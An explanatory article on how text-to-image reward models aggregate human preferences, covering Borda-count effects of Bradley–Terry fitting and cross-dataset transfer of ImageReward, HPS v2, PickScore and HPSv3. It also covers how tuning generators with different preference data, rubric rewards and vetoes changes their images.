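Suppose a third of raters rank a watercolour first, a photograph second and a cartoon third. Another third rank the photograph first, the cartoon second and the watercolour third, and the rest rank the cartoon first, the watercolour second and the photograph third. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, with two thirds preferring the watercolour to the photograph, the photograph to the cartoon, and the cartoon to the watercolour. If the dataset contains each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three images the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either image being preferred in every pair. A developer who sees only the scores would conclude that people have no preference among these images.

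The fit gets worse if nobody compares the cartoon with the watercolour. From the other two pairs, the model learns to score the watercolour 0.69 above the photograph and the photograph 0.69 above the cartoon. It therefore predicts that the watercolour would win 80% of comparisons with the cartoon, when it would win only a third.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out the general effect of fitting a reward model to people's choices. They call anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model *hidden context*, such as the rater's identity or the labelling instructions. Merging the HPD v2 and ImageReward datasets would therefore create hidden context even if all the raters had the same taste, because the two sets of labelling instructions resolve conflicts between beauty and accuracy differently.

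Their main theorem is that the fitted scores rank images by Borda count, named after a voting rule. An image's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to another candidate image. At the minimum of the loss, each image's average predicted win rate matches its observed win rate, apart from a small correction that stops scores from growing without limit. Images with higher scores also have higher predicted win rates, so sorting by score gives the same order as sorting by win rate.

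The theorem assumes unlimited labels, an equal chance that any two candidate images are compared, and a score function that can give each image any value. HPD v2's training set meets the equal-chance condition within each prompt, since each ranking covers every pair, but it has only one rater per group, which is far from unlimited labels. A neural network also can't set each image's score freely, because the same weights score all of them. The theorem therefore describes what training tends towards, and a particular reward model may depart from it.

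Shirali and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimisation, the method behind Diffusion-DPO, and to datasets in which some options appear more often than others. The order then depends on which options the raters saw. In one of their examples, two equally large groups give three options these scores:

| Option | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
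| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When option 3 makes up 2% of the options in the dataset, training ranks option 2 above option 1. When it makes up 4%, the order reverses, although no one's preferences have changed. Similarly, adding pictures from a third generator to an image dataset could change how a reward model ranks pictures from the first two.

The example is finely balanced, so Shirali and colleagues also looked for such reversals in 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. They estimated how different political groups would score the answers, then varied how often each answer appeared in comparisons. Doing so could change the ranking for 306 questions (about 20%) and the top answer for 136. Most rankings were stable, but opinions on public issues may not divide the same way as tastes in images.

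Borda count can also favour an option that few people love. Shirali and colleagues imagine one group that strongly prefers long summaries, a second that strongly prefers short ones, and a third that mildly prefers medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest average score, but it wins 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, which gives it the highest Borda count. By the same logic, training could favour moderately stylised images even when most raters prefer either plain or heavily stylised ones.

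Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the reverse risk, that a minority's strong need counts for too little. In their example, a chatbot advises students about college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. The majority's small annoyance outweighs the minority's large benefit, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. But they also warn that giving strong preferences more weight can be dangerous, because the people with the most extreme preferences would then have the most influence.

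### When averaging works

Averaging still helps when raters want the same thing and differ only through random error, because combining their labels removes much of that error. Suppose one image of a pair is better and each rater independently picks it 70% of the time. A majority of three raters picks it 78% of the time, and a majority of nine picks it 90%. A reward model can get a similar benefit from one label per pair, because it learns from thousands of comparable pairs.

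Wu and colleagues similarly argue, for HPS v2, that average preferences reflect a general tendency that a model can learn from many raters. The model's accuracy exceeded the agreement between two individual raters but fell slightly short of one rater's agreement with the average ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which fitting one score per image to everyone's labels ranks images by their average score across raters. For most ordinary distributions, this works if the deviations of individual scores from the average are independent from image to image and have the same distribution for every image.

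Random error meets this condition reasonably well, but shared tastes don't. If group B dislikes all stylised images, its deviations are negative for every stylised image and positive for every plain one. In the two-group example, a model that always picks x matches 59% of labels, while two randomly chosen raters agree only 52% of the time, so the model outperforms an individual human, as Wu and colleagues predict. But it matches 80% of group A's choices and only 10% of group B's, whereas one member of group B would match another's choices 82% of the time.

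Average ratings are more reliable for comparing whole generators than for comparing single images. *Whose Gold?* (2026) used a text dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. The crowdworkers and experts disagreed substantially on individual items, but their labels ranked the six models identically. Differences on individual items can cancel out over thousands of comparisons, and many of those that remain are too small to change a ranking of six models. Neither effect applies when a generator is tuned on a reward model, because training uses the score of each individual image.

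Averaging also relies on future users resembling the raters. A model that always picks x agrees with 59% of the labels when group A gives 70% of them, but with only 38% when group A gives 40%.

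## Does a score learned from one dataset predict the choices in another?

A reward model trained on one preference dataset usually predicts the choices in another better than chance, but worse than a model trained on that other dataset. In some tests it barely outperforms CLIP, which was not trained on preference data. The datasets differ in their prompts, candidate images, instructions and raters, and the reward models also differ in architecture, so low accuracy on a new dataset has several possible causes.

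### How the prompts differ

ImageReward and HPD v2 both use prompts from DiffusionDB, but only ImageReward keeps the users' wording. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were, selected 10,000 varied ones, and obtained valid labels for 8,878. For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues point out that style words such as "artstation", which are common in DiffusionDB, work only on generators whose training data included them. A generator trained on captions without "artstation" may ignore the word and lose comparisons as a result, even if it makes good images.

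For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues told ChatGPT to remove anything from users' prompts that was unrelated to an image's main content, such as resolution, sharpness, light, authors and websites. One user had asked for a "star wars portrait of a robert redford by greg rutkowski" and also named the character Jacen Solo. ChatGPT rewrote this as a request for a digital painting of Jacen Solo in a biomechanical suit with a sad expression. It removed the artist and the website, as intended, but also Robert Redford, who was part of the subject. The generators and raters worked from the new prompt, so the labels don't record whether an image looked like him.

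Wu and colleagues also discarded prompts that an automatic filter rated as likely to be offensive or sexual, and then those that DALL·E 2's safety checker rejected. HPS v2 therefore had few human comparisons of violent or sexual images to learn from, whereas harmlessness was one of ImageReward's criteria.

Pick-a-Pic keeps its users' prompts, but about a third of its examples use a small set of heavily repeated ones. These prompts average about 11 times as many examples as the others, so each has more influence on a reward model unless developers give its examples less weight in training.

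### How the candidate images differ

For each prompt, ImageReward uses four to nine Stable Diffusion images from DiffusionDB. Images from one generator tend to share its general strengths and faults, so raters have to choose on details such as composition, a malformed hand or a missing object. Pick-a-Pic used four models, but Wu and colleagues say the images in these earlier datasets came mainly from Stable Diffusion and its variants.

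HPD v2 contains images from generators of different types and very different quality. A weak generator's images are often blurred or distorted, so a reward model can often predict the raters' choice from general image quality, regardless of the prompt. HPS v2 matches the raters on 98.8% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, but on only 72.0% of those between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. Its average accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many pairs in the test set differ greatly in quality.

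### The transfer tests of 2023

Wu and colleagues tested six models on the ImageReward and HPD v2 test sets. The Aesthetic Score Predictor was trained on ratings of single images and scores an image without using its prompt.

| Model | Source of its training data | Accuracy on ImageReward | Accuracy on HPD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | captioned images, no preferences | 57.1% | 65.1% |
| Aesthetic Score Predictor | ratings of single images | 57.4% | 76.8% |
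| ImageReward | ImageReward | 65.1% | 74.0% |
| HPS | HPD v1 | 61.2% | 77.6% |
| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic | 62.9% | 79.8% |
| HPS v2 | HPD v2 | 65.7% | 83.3% |

HPS v2 matches ImageReward on ImageReward's own test set, which is good evidence that some of what it learned carries over to another dataset. Its 0.6-point lead is too small to matter, because chance alone would produce differences of about that size between two equally good models on a test set of 6,399 comparisons.

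The Aesthetic Score Predictor beats ImageReward on HPD v2 without using the prompt. Much of the accuracy on that test set must therefore come from distinguishing attractive images from unattractive ones. This fits the HPD v2 guide, which prioritized clear differences in attractiveness over match to the prompt. On ImageReward's test set, where the images are more alike, the same predictor is barely more accurate than CLIP.

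A model has an advantage on its own test set because the same kinds of people labelled the training and test images, under the same instructions and for similar prompts, and some of the same generators made the images. If these raters liked saturated colours, a model that learned this preference would be more accurate on the test set but less accurate with raters who didn't share it. Wu and colleagues also chose HPS v2's training settings on the HPD v2 test set, but this probably added less than a percentage point to its accuracy, since most of the other settings they tried gave between 82.7% and 83.3%.

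The two columns also have different upper limits. Because the HPD v2 test labels appear to combine ten raters' rankings, a model that perfectly captured the group's average preference could approach 100%, above the 85.0% for a single rater.

ImageReward's test labels normally come from one person each, and no model can predict every case where that person disagrees with the majority. If two raters would agree on 65.3% of the test pairs, as they did on the separate set of 40 prompts, the highest possible accuracy is between 65.3% and 77.7%. It is 65.3% if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the others, and 77.7% if they split in the same proportion on every pair. HPS v2's 65.7% could therefore be close to the highest possible accuracy or 12 points below it.

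### HPSv3 and newer generators

The generators in HPD v2 date from 2023 or earlier. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) extended HPD v2 into HPDv3, a dataset of 1.17 million choices. They generated new images for HPD v2's prompts with ten newer models, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. They also collected 57,759 high-quality photographs, captioned them with vision-language models, and generated images from the captions. The remaining data came from Midjourney, a commercial generator, and recorded which images its users had selected.

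Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, except for the Midjourney images. Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' choice exceeded 95%. This filter removes many labelling errors, but it also removes pairs on which careful people disagree.

Their reward model, HPSv3, starts from Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model that processes the image and prompt together. CLIP instead turns each into a separate vector before comparing them. HPSv3 also represents an image's score as a range of plausible values, with a mean μ and a spread s, instead of a single number. The predicted probability that raters prefer image 1 is

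P = average of σ(r₁ − r₂), with r₁ drawn from N(μ₁, s₁) and r₂ from N(μ₂, s₂).

Suppose each image's score follows a normal distribution. If the two means differ by 2 and both standard deviations are zero, the image with the higher mean has an 88% chance of being preferred, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If both standard deviations are 2, the chance falls to about 73%. A surprising label therefore changes the model less when the standard deviations are large than when they are small.

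Ma and colleagues repeated the earlier tests and added two test sets. The next table also includes MPS, a 2024 reward model trained on a separate dataset.

| Model | Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic | Accuracy on HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.8% | 48.6% |
| Aesthetic Score Predictor | 56.8% | 59.9% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% | 58.6% |
| HPS | 66.7% | 63.8% |
| PickScore | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| HPS v2 | 63.8% | 65.3% |
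| MPS | 63.1% | 64.3% |
| HPSv3 | 72.8% | 76.9% |

Scores learned from other datasets transfer weakly to Pick-a-Pic. ImageReward was trained on more than 130,000 labelled pairs, yet it beats CLIP there by only 0.3 points, and HPS v2 beats CLIP by 3.0 points. PickScore beats HPS v2 by 6.7 points on Pick-a-Pic but trails it by 3.5 points on HPD v2, which is consistent with each having an advantage on its own dataset.

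HPS also predicts the choices in Pick-a-Pic better than its successor, HPS v2, although it learned from far fewer choices. HPS learned from Discord users choosing among images for their own prompts, much as Pick-a-Pic's users did, while HPS v2 learned from contractors judging images for rewritten prompts. The similarity of the data seems to have mattered more than its amount, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the raters.

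On HPDv3, every older model predicts less than 66% of the choices, while HPSv3 predicts 76.9%. The older models' errors therefore come partly from missing patterns that another model can learn, not only from people disagreeing about the images.

HPSv3 also does well on other datasets, with 66.8% on ImageReward and 85.4% on HPD v2. But HPDv3 builds on HPD v2, and Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 on 1.5 million pairs, more than HPDv3 contains. HPSv3's scores on HPD v2 and Pick-a-Pic may therefore not measure transfer to unfamiliar data.

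Small differences in these tables mean little, because a public model's accuracy can change when its evaluation is repeated. For PickScore on ImageReward's test set, Ma and colleagues report 61.6%, while Wu and colleagues report 62.9%.

Older models are better at ranking whole generators than at predicting individual choices. Ma and colleagues compared each model's ranking of generators with a human ranking, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. HPSv3 reached 0.94, HPS v2 0.87 and CLIP 0.30. But HPS v2 gave FLUX.1-dev, Infinity and Playground v2.5 identical scores, so it was little help in choosing among the better generators.

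### Scoring stronger and already tuned generators

Developers also use reward models to score two kinds of image unlike those in the training data. Some come from new generators that may be better than any in that data, and others come from generators whose images change during reward optimisation while the reward model stays the same. *HPSv3++* (2026) describes a reward model designed for both situations.

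HPDv3++ is a dataset of about 212,000 pairs designed to cover stronger generators. Its developers used Qwen-Image, a newer model absent from HPDv3, to generate six images for each of about 185,000 prompts. Raters picked the best and worst of the six, once for how well they followed the prompt and once for how good they looked. Because both images in each pair come from the same generator, a reward model can't succeed by recognising the weaker generator. The pairs also resemble those in tuning, where the reward model compares images from one generator.

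The developers removed a label if both HPSv3 and an AI judge (a general vision-language model) disagreed with it. Together with other cleaning, this reduced the prompt-following pairs from about 145,000 to 95,000 and the aesthetic pairs from about 164,000 to 117,000. The test pairs come from the cleaned dataset, so they are probably easier for models that resemble HPSv3 or the AI judge.

The first stage of training adds the new preferences while limiting what the model forgets. At each step, it calculates the change in the weights that would best fit a batch of new pairs, g_new, and the change that would best fit a batch from HPDv3, g_ref. If the two point in broadly compatible directions, training uses g_new. If they conflict, it uses

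g = g_new − (g_new · g_ref / ‖g_ref‖²) g_ref,

which removes the part of the new change that would undo the old learning. For example, if g_ref is (1, 0) and g_new is (−1, 2), training uses (0, 2). A small enough step in that direction leaves the fit to the HPDv3 batch almost unchanged.

The second stage lets the score depend on how capable the generator is and how long it has been tuned. A small network infers capability from the images, and the developer supplies the tuning step. Both values adjust the last part of the reward model. The data for this stage combine labelled aesthetic pairs with unlabelled images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL (a larger Stable Diffusion model) and Qwen-Image. They also include images from six points during the tuning of SDXL and FLUX.1-dev.

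Training on the unlabelled images rewards the model for spreading out its scores among images for the same prompt, so that the scores stay informative as tuning makes the images more alike. In one example, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during tuning, while that of HPSv3++ rose from 1.23 to 2.67.

A wider spread doesn't show that the model has found real differences in quality, because doubling every score would double the spread and leave the ranking unchanged. In another test, the developers kept the images fixed and changed only the tuning step they gave the model. The average spread for Stable Diffusion 1.5 images rose from 0.72 to 1.05, so some of the increase comes from the step number rather than the images.

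The gains in predicting human choices are better evidence. *HPSv3++* reports these results:

| Test set | HPSv3 | HPSv3++ |
|---|---|---|
| HPDv3 | 76.9% | 86.7% |
| GenAI-Bench | 70.8% | 76.3% |
| MJ-Bench, match to prompt | 69.0% | 69.8% |
| MJ-Bench, image quality | 97.6% | 98.7% |
| HPDv3++, aesthetics | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| HPDv3++, match to prompt | 73.3% | 88.1% |

On the older datasets, HPSv3++ scores slightly lower than HPSv3, with 66.0% on ImageReward and 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic. No model in these comparisons exceeds 67.5% on ImageReward, which is only 1.8 points above HPS v2's score in 2023. Either little more about those single labels can be predicted from the images and prompts, or all the models miss the same things.

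The source of the HPDv3 gain is uncertain. Accuracy on HPDv3 was 76.5% after the first stage, so the whole improvement came from the second. That stage also trains the model to rank images from different generators, and HPDv3 contains many such comparisons. Part of the gain could come from learning which generators are stronger, which would help little when all the images come from one generator. But the second stage also raised accuracy in judging which HPDv3++ image better matches the prompt, from 79.8% to 88.1%, and those pairs all come from Qwen-Image. The developers did not test a version without the cross-generator ranking to measure its contribution.

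### When reward models disagree

Reward models with similar accuracy can rank images differently. In *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, Kim and Mills (2026) tested whether choosing images for one score also raised others. They trained small networks to predict a finished image's score from only the prompt and starting noise. For each prompt, a network picked the starting noise with the highest predicted score out of 100, and the generator made an image from that noise only. The generator's weights did not change.

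In one experiment, Kim and Mills used networks to select the noise from which SDXL generated images for 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts, with HPS v2's score as the target. They compared the results with images from noise that no network had selected. With their most successful network, HPS v2's score rose on 58 prompts, HPSv3's on 61, PickScore's on 56 and ImageReward's on 43. All four scores rose on only 16 prompts.

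These counts partly reflect weak selection, since even the target score did not rise on 42 prompts. A more informative measure is how often the reward models agreed on an improvement, which can be calculated from the published counts.

| Reward models compared | Both scores rose | Neither rose | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 and HPSv3 | 43 | 24 | 67% |
| HPS v2 and PickScore | 41 | 27 | 68% |
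| HPSv3 and PickScore | 42 | 25 | 67% |
| HPS v2 and ImageReward | 30 | 29 | 59% |
| HPSv3 and ImageReward | 29 | 25 | 54% |
| PickScore and ImageReward | 27 | 28 | 55% |

HPS v2, HPSv3 and PickScore agree with each other about as often as two people do when comparing images of similar quality. They agree with ImageReward only slightly more often than they would by chance. With 100 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points, so the evidence for a gap between ImageReward and the others is suggestive, and the smaller differences aren't meaningful.

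For the prompt "Four dogs on the street", two of the networks led to images with four dogs, and HPS v2 and HPSv3 gave these images their highest scores. ImageReward gave one of them its lowest score, below that of the image from unselected noise. PickScore gave its highest score to an image with only three dogs.

Kim and Mills nevertheless describe the transfer between scores as largely positive, because average scores often rose together. But an average can rise even when most images score lower, so a developer who checks only the average could miss the decline. When Kim and Mills used PickScore as the target instead, ImageReward's average score on the same 100 prompts rose from 0.58 to 0.64, although only 46 of the individual images scored higher. The gains must have been larger, on average, than the losses.

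The experiment included no human comparisons of the images, so its results can't show which reward model was right when two disagreed. It also applied far less optimization pressure than tuning a generator's weights would.

### Which differences cause poor transfer

Architecture is the easiest cause to isolate because researchers can train different models on the same choices. Ma and colleagues trained CLIP and two sizes of Qwen2-VL on HPSv3's training data. For comparison, the table also includes HPS v2, which uses the same version of CLIP but was trained on HPD v2.

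| Model and training data | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, HPD v2 (HPS v2) | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| CLIP, HPSv3's data | 62.4% | 63.9% | 82.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 2B, HPSv3's data | 57.9% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, HPSv3's data | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

Training on the newer data did not help CLIP, even on HPDv3, where it scored lower than HPS v2. The larger Qwen model, trained on the same data, beat CLIP by 13.4 points on HPDv3. Most of HPSv3's advantage over HPS v2 on newer images therefore seems to depend on the model's ability to use the data. But Ma and colleagues gave all three models the same training settings, which may have suited CLIP less well than those Wu and colleagues chose for it.

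The change in architecture also combines several differences. The larger Qwen model has more parameters, different earlier training and higher-resolution input. HPS v2 shrinks images to 224 pixels across and reads at most 77 tokens (words or parts of words) of a prompt, while HPSv3 works with images of up to 448 pixels. The smaller Qwen model does worse than CLIP on ImageReward, so using a vision-language model doesn't by itself guarantee better results. Switching to a score with a spread added only 0.6 points on HPDv3, but 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic.

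Xu and colleagues found a smaller effect of architecture on their own data. After training on 8,000 prompts, BLIP, another model that links images and text, reached 65.1%, while CLIP reached 63.0%. BLIP reached 63.1% with just 1,000 prompts, so the amount of data also matters, and it varies greatly between the datasets.

HPD v2's test set allows a fairly direct test of the effect of changing the candidate images, because the raters, instructions and sources of prompts are the same throughout, but five of the nine generators supplied no training images. The next table shows averages of Wu and colleagues' results for each pairing of generators, excluding photographs.

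| Generators compared | HPS v2's accuracy | Agreement of two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the training set | 74.6% | 65.1% |
| Only one in the training set | 89.5% | 84.9% |
| Neither in the training set | 75.1% | 71.6% |

HPS v2's accuracy exceeds rater agreement by 9.5 points for generators in the training set, but by only 3.5 points for unfamiliar ones. Most of this drop comes from pairs that include one generator, VQGAN+CLIP. HPS v2 predicted only 51.5% of the choices between VQGAN+CLIP and VQ-Diffusion, although two raters agreed 65.3% of the time. Without VQGAN+CLIP, accuracy for pairs of unfamiliar generators would average 81.5%, compared with 74.2% rater agreement.

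VQGAN+CLIP creates an image by adjusting it until CLIP rates it a close match to the prompt. HPS v2 is a tuned version of CLIP, so it may overrate images that exploit CLIP's errors. This explanation is incomplete, because FuseDream also optimises images with CLIP and HPS v2's accuracy did not drop in the same way on its images. All five unfamiliar generators also scored below Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2 in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. The test therefore shows that HPS v2 usually remains accurate on weaker generators that were absent from its training data, but it does not establish this for stronger ones.

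Evidence about prompts is less direct. Xu and colleagues used ImageReward to rank six generators, first on users' prompts and then on photo captions. On users' prompts, its ranking matched the human one exactly, with Openjourney first and DALL·E 2 third. On photo captions, those two generators swapped places. The reward model was the same both times, so the prompts probably caused most of the change, although the images for the captions also had a lower resolution. People did not rank the generators on the captions, so it is unclear whether their preferences would have changed too or ImageReward was wrong.

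None of these comparisons isolates the effect of instructions or raters. HPD v2 and ImageReward differ in their instructions, raters, prompts and images, so a model's lower accuracy on one of them doesn't show that its raters have different tastes. The Rapidata study found that changing the question could change how the generators ranked, so instructions are a plausible cause of the lower accuracy, but the study did not test reward models across datasets. Researchers would need to have the same people judge the same pairs under both guides to isolate the effect of instructions, and have both pools judge the same pairs under one guide to isolate the effect of raters.

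## How do the generated images change when the preference data change?

Tuning the same generator with reward models trained on different votes gives different images, and AI judges may disagree about which are better. Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev twice, once with a reward model they had trained on Arena votes and once with PickScore, which was trained on Pick-a-Pic. The Arena version had the higher win rate against the original generator when Gemini-3.5-flash was the judge, but the PickScore version had the higher win rate when the judge was GPT-5.4.

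### Arena votes and Pick-a-Pic choices

Both runs used the same 10,000 Arena prompts. At each step, the generator made 24 images for each of 48 prompts. Training then moved it towards images that scored above the average for their prompt and away from those below. The judges compared the tuned and original models on 1,000 other prompts. They saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and if a judge changed its choice, the pair counted as half a win.

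The table shows the tuned model's win rate over the original. Each row beginning with "plus" adds a check to the row above it. Faithfulness checks test for everything the prompt requests, constraint checks test for unwanted additions, and vetoes block known faults. Every Ideogram-4 run also had a reward for correct lettering, because tuning without it damaged that generator's ability to write text.

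| Generator and rewards | Arena reward model, Gemini judge | PickScore, Gemini judge | Arena reward model, GPT judge | PickScore, GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2, preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| plus faithfulness | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| plus constraints | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |
| plus vetoes | 63.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| average of the last two models | 66.0% | 62.6% | 57.2% | 62.3% |
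| Ideogram-4, preference only | 26.6% | 33.4% | 28.5% | 40.3% |
| plus faithfulness | 40.1% | 52.4% | 57.9% | 45.1% |
| plus constraints | 55.3% | 53.7% | 62.3% | 52.5% |

With the preference reward alone, the Arena version of FLUX.2 leads by 4.6 percentage points under Gemini and trails by 10 points under GPT. These win rates each have a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the choice of test prompts can't explain the reversal. Ban and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance variation in training might explain it.

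Gemini favours the Arena version in all five FLUX.2 rows, while GPT favours the PickScore version in four. On Ideogram-4, both judges favour PickScore when it is the only preference reward, which doesn't fit the explanation that each judge matches the preferences in one dataset. When faithfulness checks are added, Gemini rates the Arena version worse than the original generator and the PickScore version slightly better, while GPT finds the opposite, so a developer's conclusion would depend on which judge they used.

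The Gemini figures are probably slightly too high because Ban and colleagues saved five checkpoints from each run and reported the one that did best under Gemini on the same 1,000 prompts. Gemini models had also filtered the prompts, expanded them before generation and written the questions for the checks, so Gemini's judgments were not fully independent of the training.

The Arena reward model and PickScore differ in the votes they were trained on, the images people compared and the model architecture, so even a consistent result would not show that Arena's voters have better or worse taste than Pick-a-Pic's users. The Arena reward model starts from Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters, while PickScore is a much smaller model based on CLIP.

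### Checks for what the votes miss

Training on preference rewards made FLUX.2 worse at following prompts. In comparisons judged by Gemini, both trained versions lost to the original on faithfulness to the prompt, and they lost more often as training continued. The Arena version's images were still at least as attractive as the original's. Ban and colleagues attribute the decline in faithfulness to the use of a single score, which lets a gain in beauty make up for a missing object.

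They therefore added what they call rubric rewards. For the faithfulness reward, a language model turned each prompt into yes-or-no questions, about 18 on average. For a mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys, the questions included whether the image contains a mandala, whether it is symmetrical and whether the skulls are tiny. Some questions depend on others, so an image without a mandala also fails the question about symmetry. A vision-language model answered the questions for each generated image, and the reward was the share of yes answers.

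This reward can encourage a generator to add objects just to make them easy to recognise. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The model trained with preference and faithfulness rewards also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The constraint reward discourages such additions with questions about the background, the style and unrequested objects.

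Only some prompts need this restraint. Ban and colleagues classed 31% of their training prompts as strict, such as one for a pixel-art spaceship with no background, and applied the constraint reward only to those. For other prompts, such as "cat in red moccasins", the generator could still add a setting. When they applied the constraint reward to every prompt, FLUX.2's win rate as judged by Gemini fell from 64.2% to 60.5% with the Arena reward model, and some backgrounds became plain white.

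To combine the rewards, the researchers put them on a common scale. They subtracted each reward's average over the current batch of images and divided by its standard deviation. The total for an image is then

R = z_pref + z_faith + g · z_constr,

where the three z values are the rescaled rewards for preference, faithfulness and constraints, and g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for all others.

Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of the best FLUX.2 model trained with this total and found that the two faults described earlier, unrequested garbled text and unwanted photographic realism, recurred. For example, when a prompt named the storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow, the original generator kept her style, but the tuned model made the picture look like a photograph.

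The vetoes target these two faults. If a detector finds one, any positive preference reward for that image becomes zero. Suppose an image has a preference reward of 1.5 and a faithfulness reward of −0.5, for a total of 1.0. If it contains garbled text, the total falls to −0.5. An image without the fault gets no bonus, so the generator can't raise its reward just by satisfying the detector. When Ban and colleagues added a bonus for passing the detectors in a comparison run, the win rate under Gemini was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% without the bonus.

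Training with vetoes left the model's overall win rate about the same but changed why its images won. Faithfulness accounted for 16% of its wins instead of 9%, and clean lettering for 9% instead of 3%. Averaging the weights of the models trained with and without vetoes gave the best result for both reward models and both judges.

These additions often mattered more than the choice of votes. With Gemini as the judge, the faithfulness reward alone raised FLUX.2's win rate by 8 points with the Arena reward model and 12 with PickScore. The two reward models differed by at most 6 points in any FLUX.2 row.

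### More votes and cleaner prompts

More votes also helped. Ban and colleagues saved the Arena reward model at several points in its training and used each version, along with the faithfulness and constraint rewards, to tune FLUX.2.

| Votes used to train the reward model | Tuned FLUX.2's win rate, Gemini judge |
|---|---|
| about 10,000 | 53.7% |
| about 100,000 | 60.7% |
| about 500,000 | 61.1% |
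| about 5.6 million | 64.2% |

Most of the gain came from the first 100,000 votes. But the reward model learned from about a thousand pairs at a time, so the 10,000-vote version trained for only about ten steps. Some of its weakness may come from too little training rather than too few votes. A developer with only 10,000 votes could train on them several times and might do better than 53.7%.

The same figures suggest that the number of votes doesn't explain the Arena version's lead over PickScore under Gemini. The reward model trained on 100,000 Arena votes led to a higher win rate than PickScore's 58.1%, although Pick-a-Pic contains more than half a million choices. The Arena reward model's larger architecture, the newer candidate images or the voters themselves could account for the difference.

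The choice of tuning prompts had a similar effect to the last tenfold increase in votes. Before tuning, Ban and colleagues removed requests to edit images, very short prompts, prompts that depended on obscure names, and prompts that weren't in English. With the same reward model and judge, a generator tuned on 100,000 unfiltered prompts scored 3.6 points lower than one tuned on 10,000 filtered prompts.

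The 1,000 test prompts had passed the same filter, however, which favours the generator tuned on filtered prompts. The comparison doesn't show which generator would work better for a five-word prompt in Portuguese. In a separate test on 791 prompts from another benchmark, the final FLUX.2 model won 60.1% of comparisons judged by Gemini, down from 66.0% on Arena's own prompts. Ban and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's prompts are simpler and leave less room for improvement.

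People compared only a few of these models, in blind votes on Arena's leaderboard. The final FLUX.2 model's gain there was equivalent to the 60% win rate mentioned earlier. If that model was the version tuned with the Arena reward model, Gemini's estimate of 66% was too high and GPT's 57% was slightly too low. Ideogram-4 gained 19.5 points on the leaderboard, equivalent to a win rate of about 53%. Gemini's estimate of 55% was close to that, but GPT's 62% was far too high. Neither judge was consistently closer to the voters' results, and the voters did not directly compare images from the Arena and PickScore versions of the same generator.

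### One generator tuned on four datasets

Wu, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, used human judges to compare preference datasets. They tuned separate versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward, HPD and Pick-a-Pic, using a form of direct preference optimisation with the same settings each time. A fourth version used VisionPrefer, their own dataset of 1.2 million choices, all of which the AI model GPT-4 Vision labelled.

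Three people then ranked the results. The table shows how often each tuned model beat the original on three sets of prompts. The last column pools the published win counts, which imply about 1,240 comparisons for each model.

| Training data | DiffusionDB prompts | ImageReward prompts | HPD v2 prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 54.3% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 54.5% |
| HPD | 57.1% | 55.7% | 54.5% | 55.8% |
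| Pick-a-Pic | 59.4% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 58.7% |
| VisionPrefer | 59.0% | 59.2% | 59.4% | 59.2% |

These raters judged that all four datasets improved the images. Pick-a-Pic's 4-point lead over ImageReward is suggestive, at about twice its standard error, but the gap between Pick-a-Pic and VisionPrefer is far too small to matter. Generators gained no advantage on test prompts that matched their training data. The version tuned on ImageReward came last on ImageReward's prompts, and the one tuned on HPD came last on HPD v2's.

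For each prompt, a generator made 64 images, the corresponding reward model picked three, and the raters ranked only those. A dataset could therefore do well because it improved the generator or because its reward model was good at picking images. The datasets also differ greatly in size, and VisionPrefer includes images from SDXL, which is stronger than the generators used for most of the older data.

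The advantage of Pick-a-Pic disappeared when Wu, Huang and Wei tuned the same generator with reward models instead. PickScore and HPS v2 gave win rates between 56.7% and 58.2%, and the two were within half a percentage point of each other on each of the three prompt sets. Which dataset looks best therefore depends partly on how a developer uses it.

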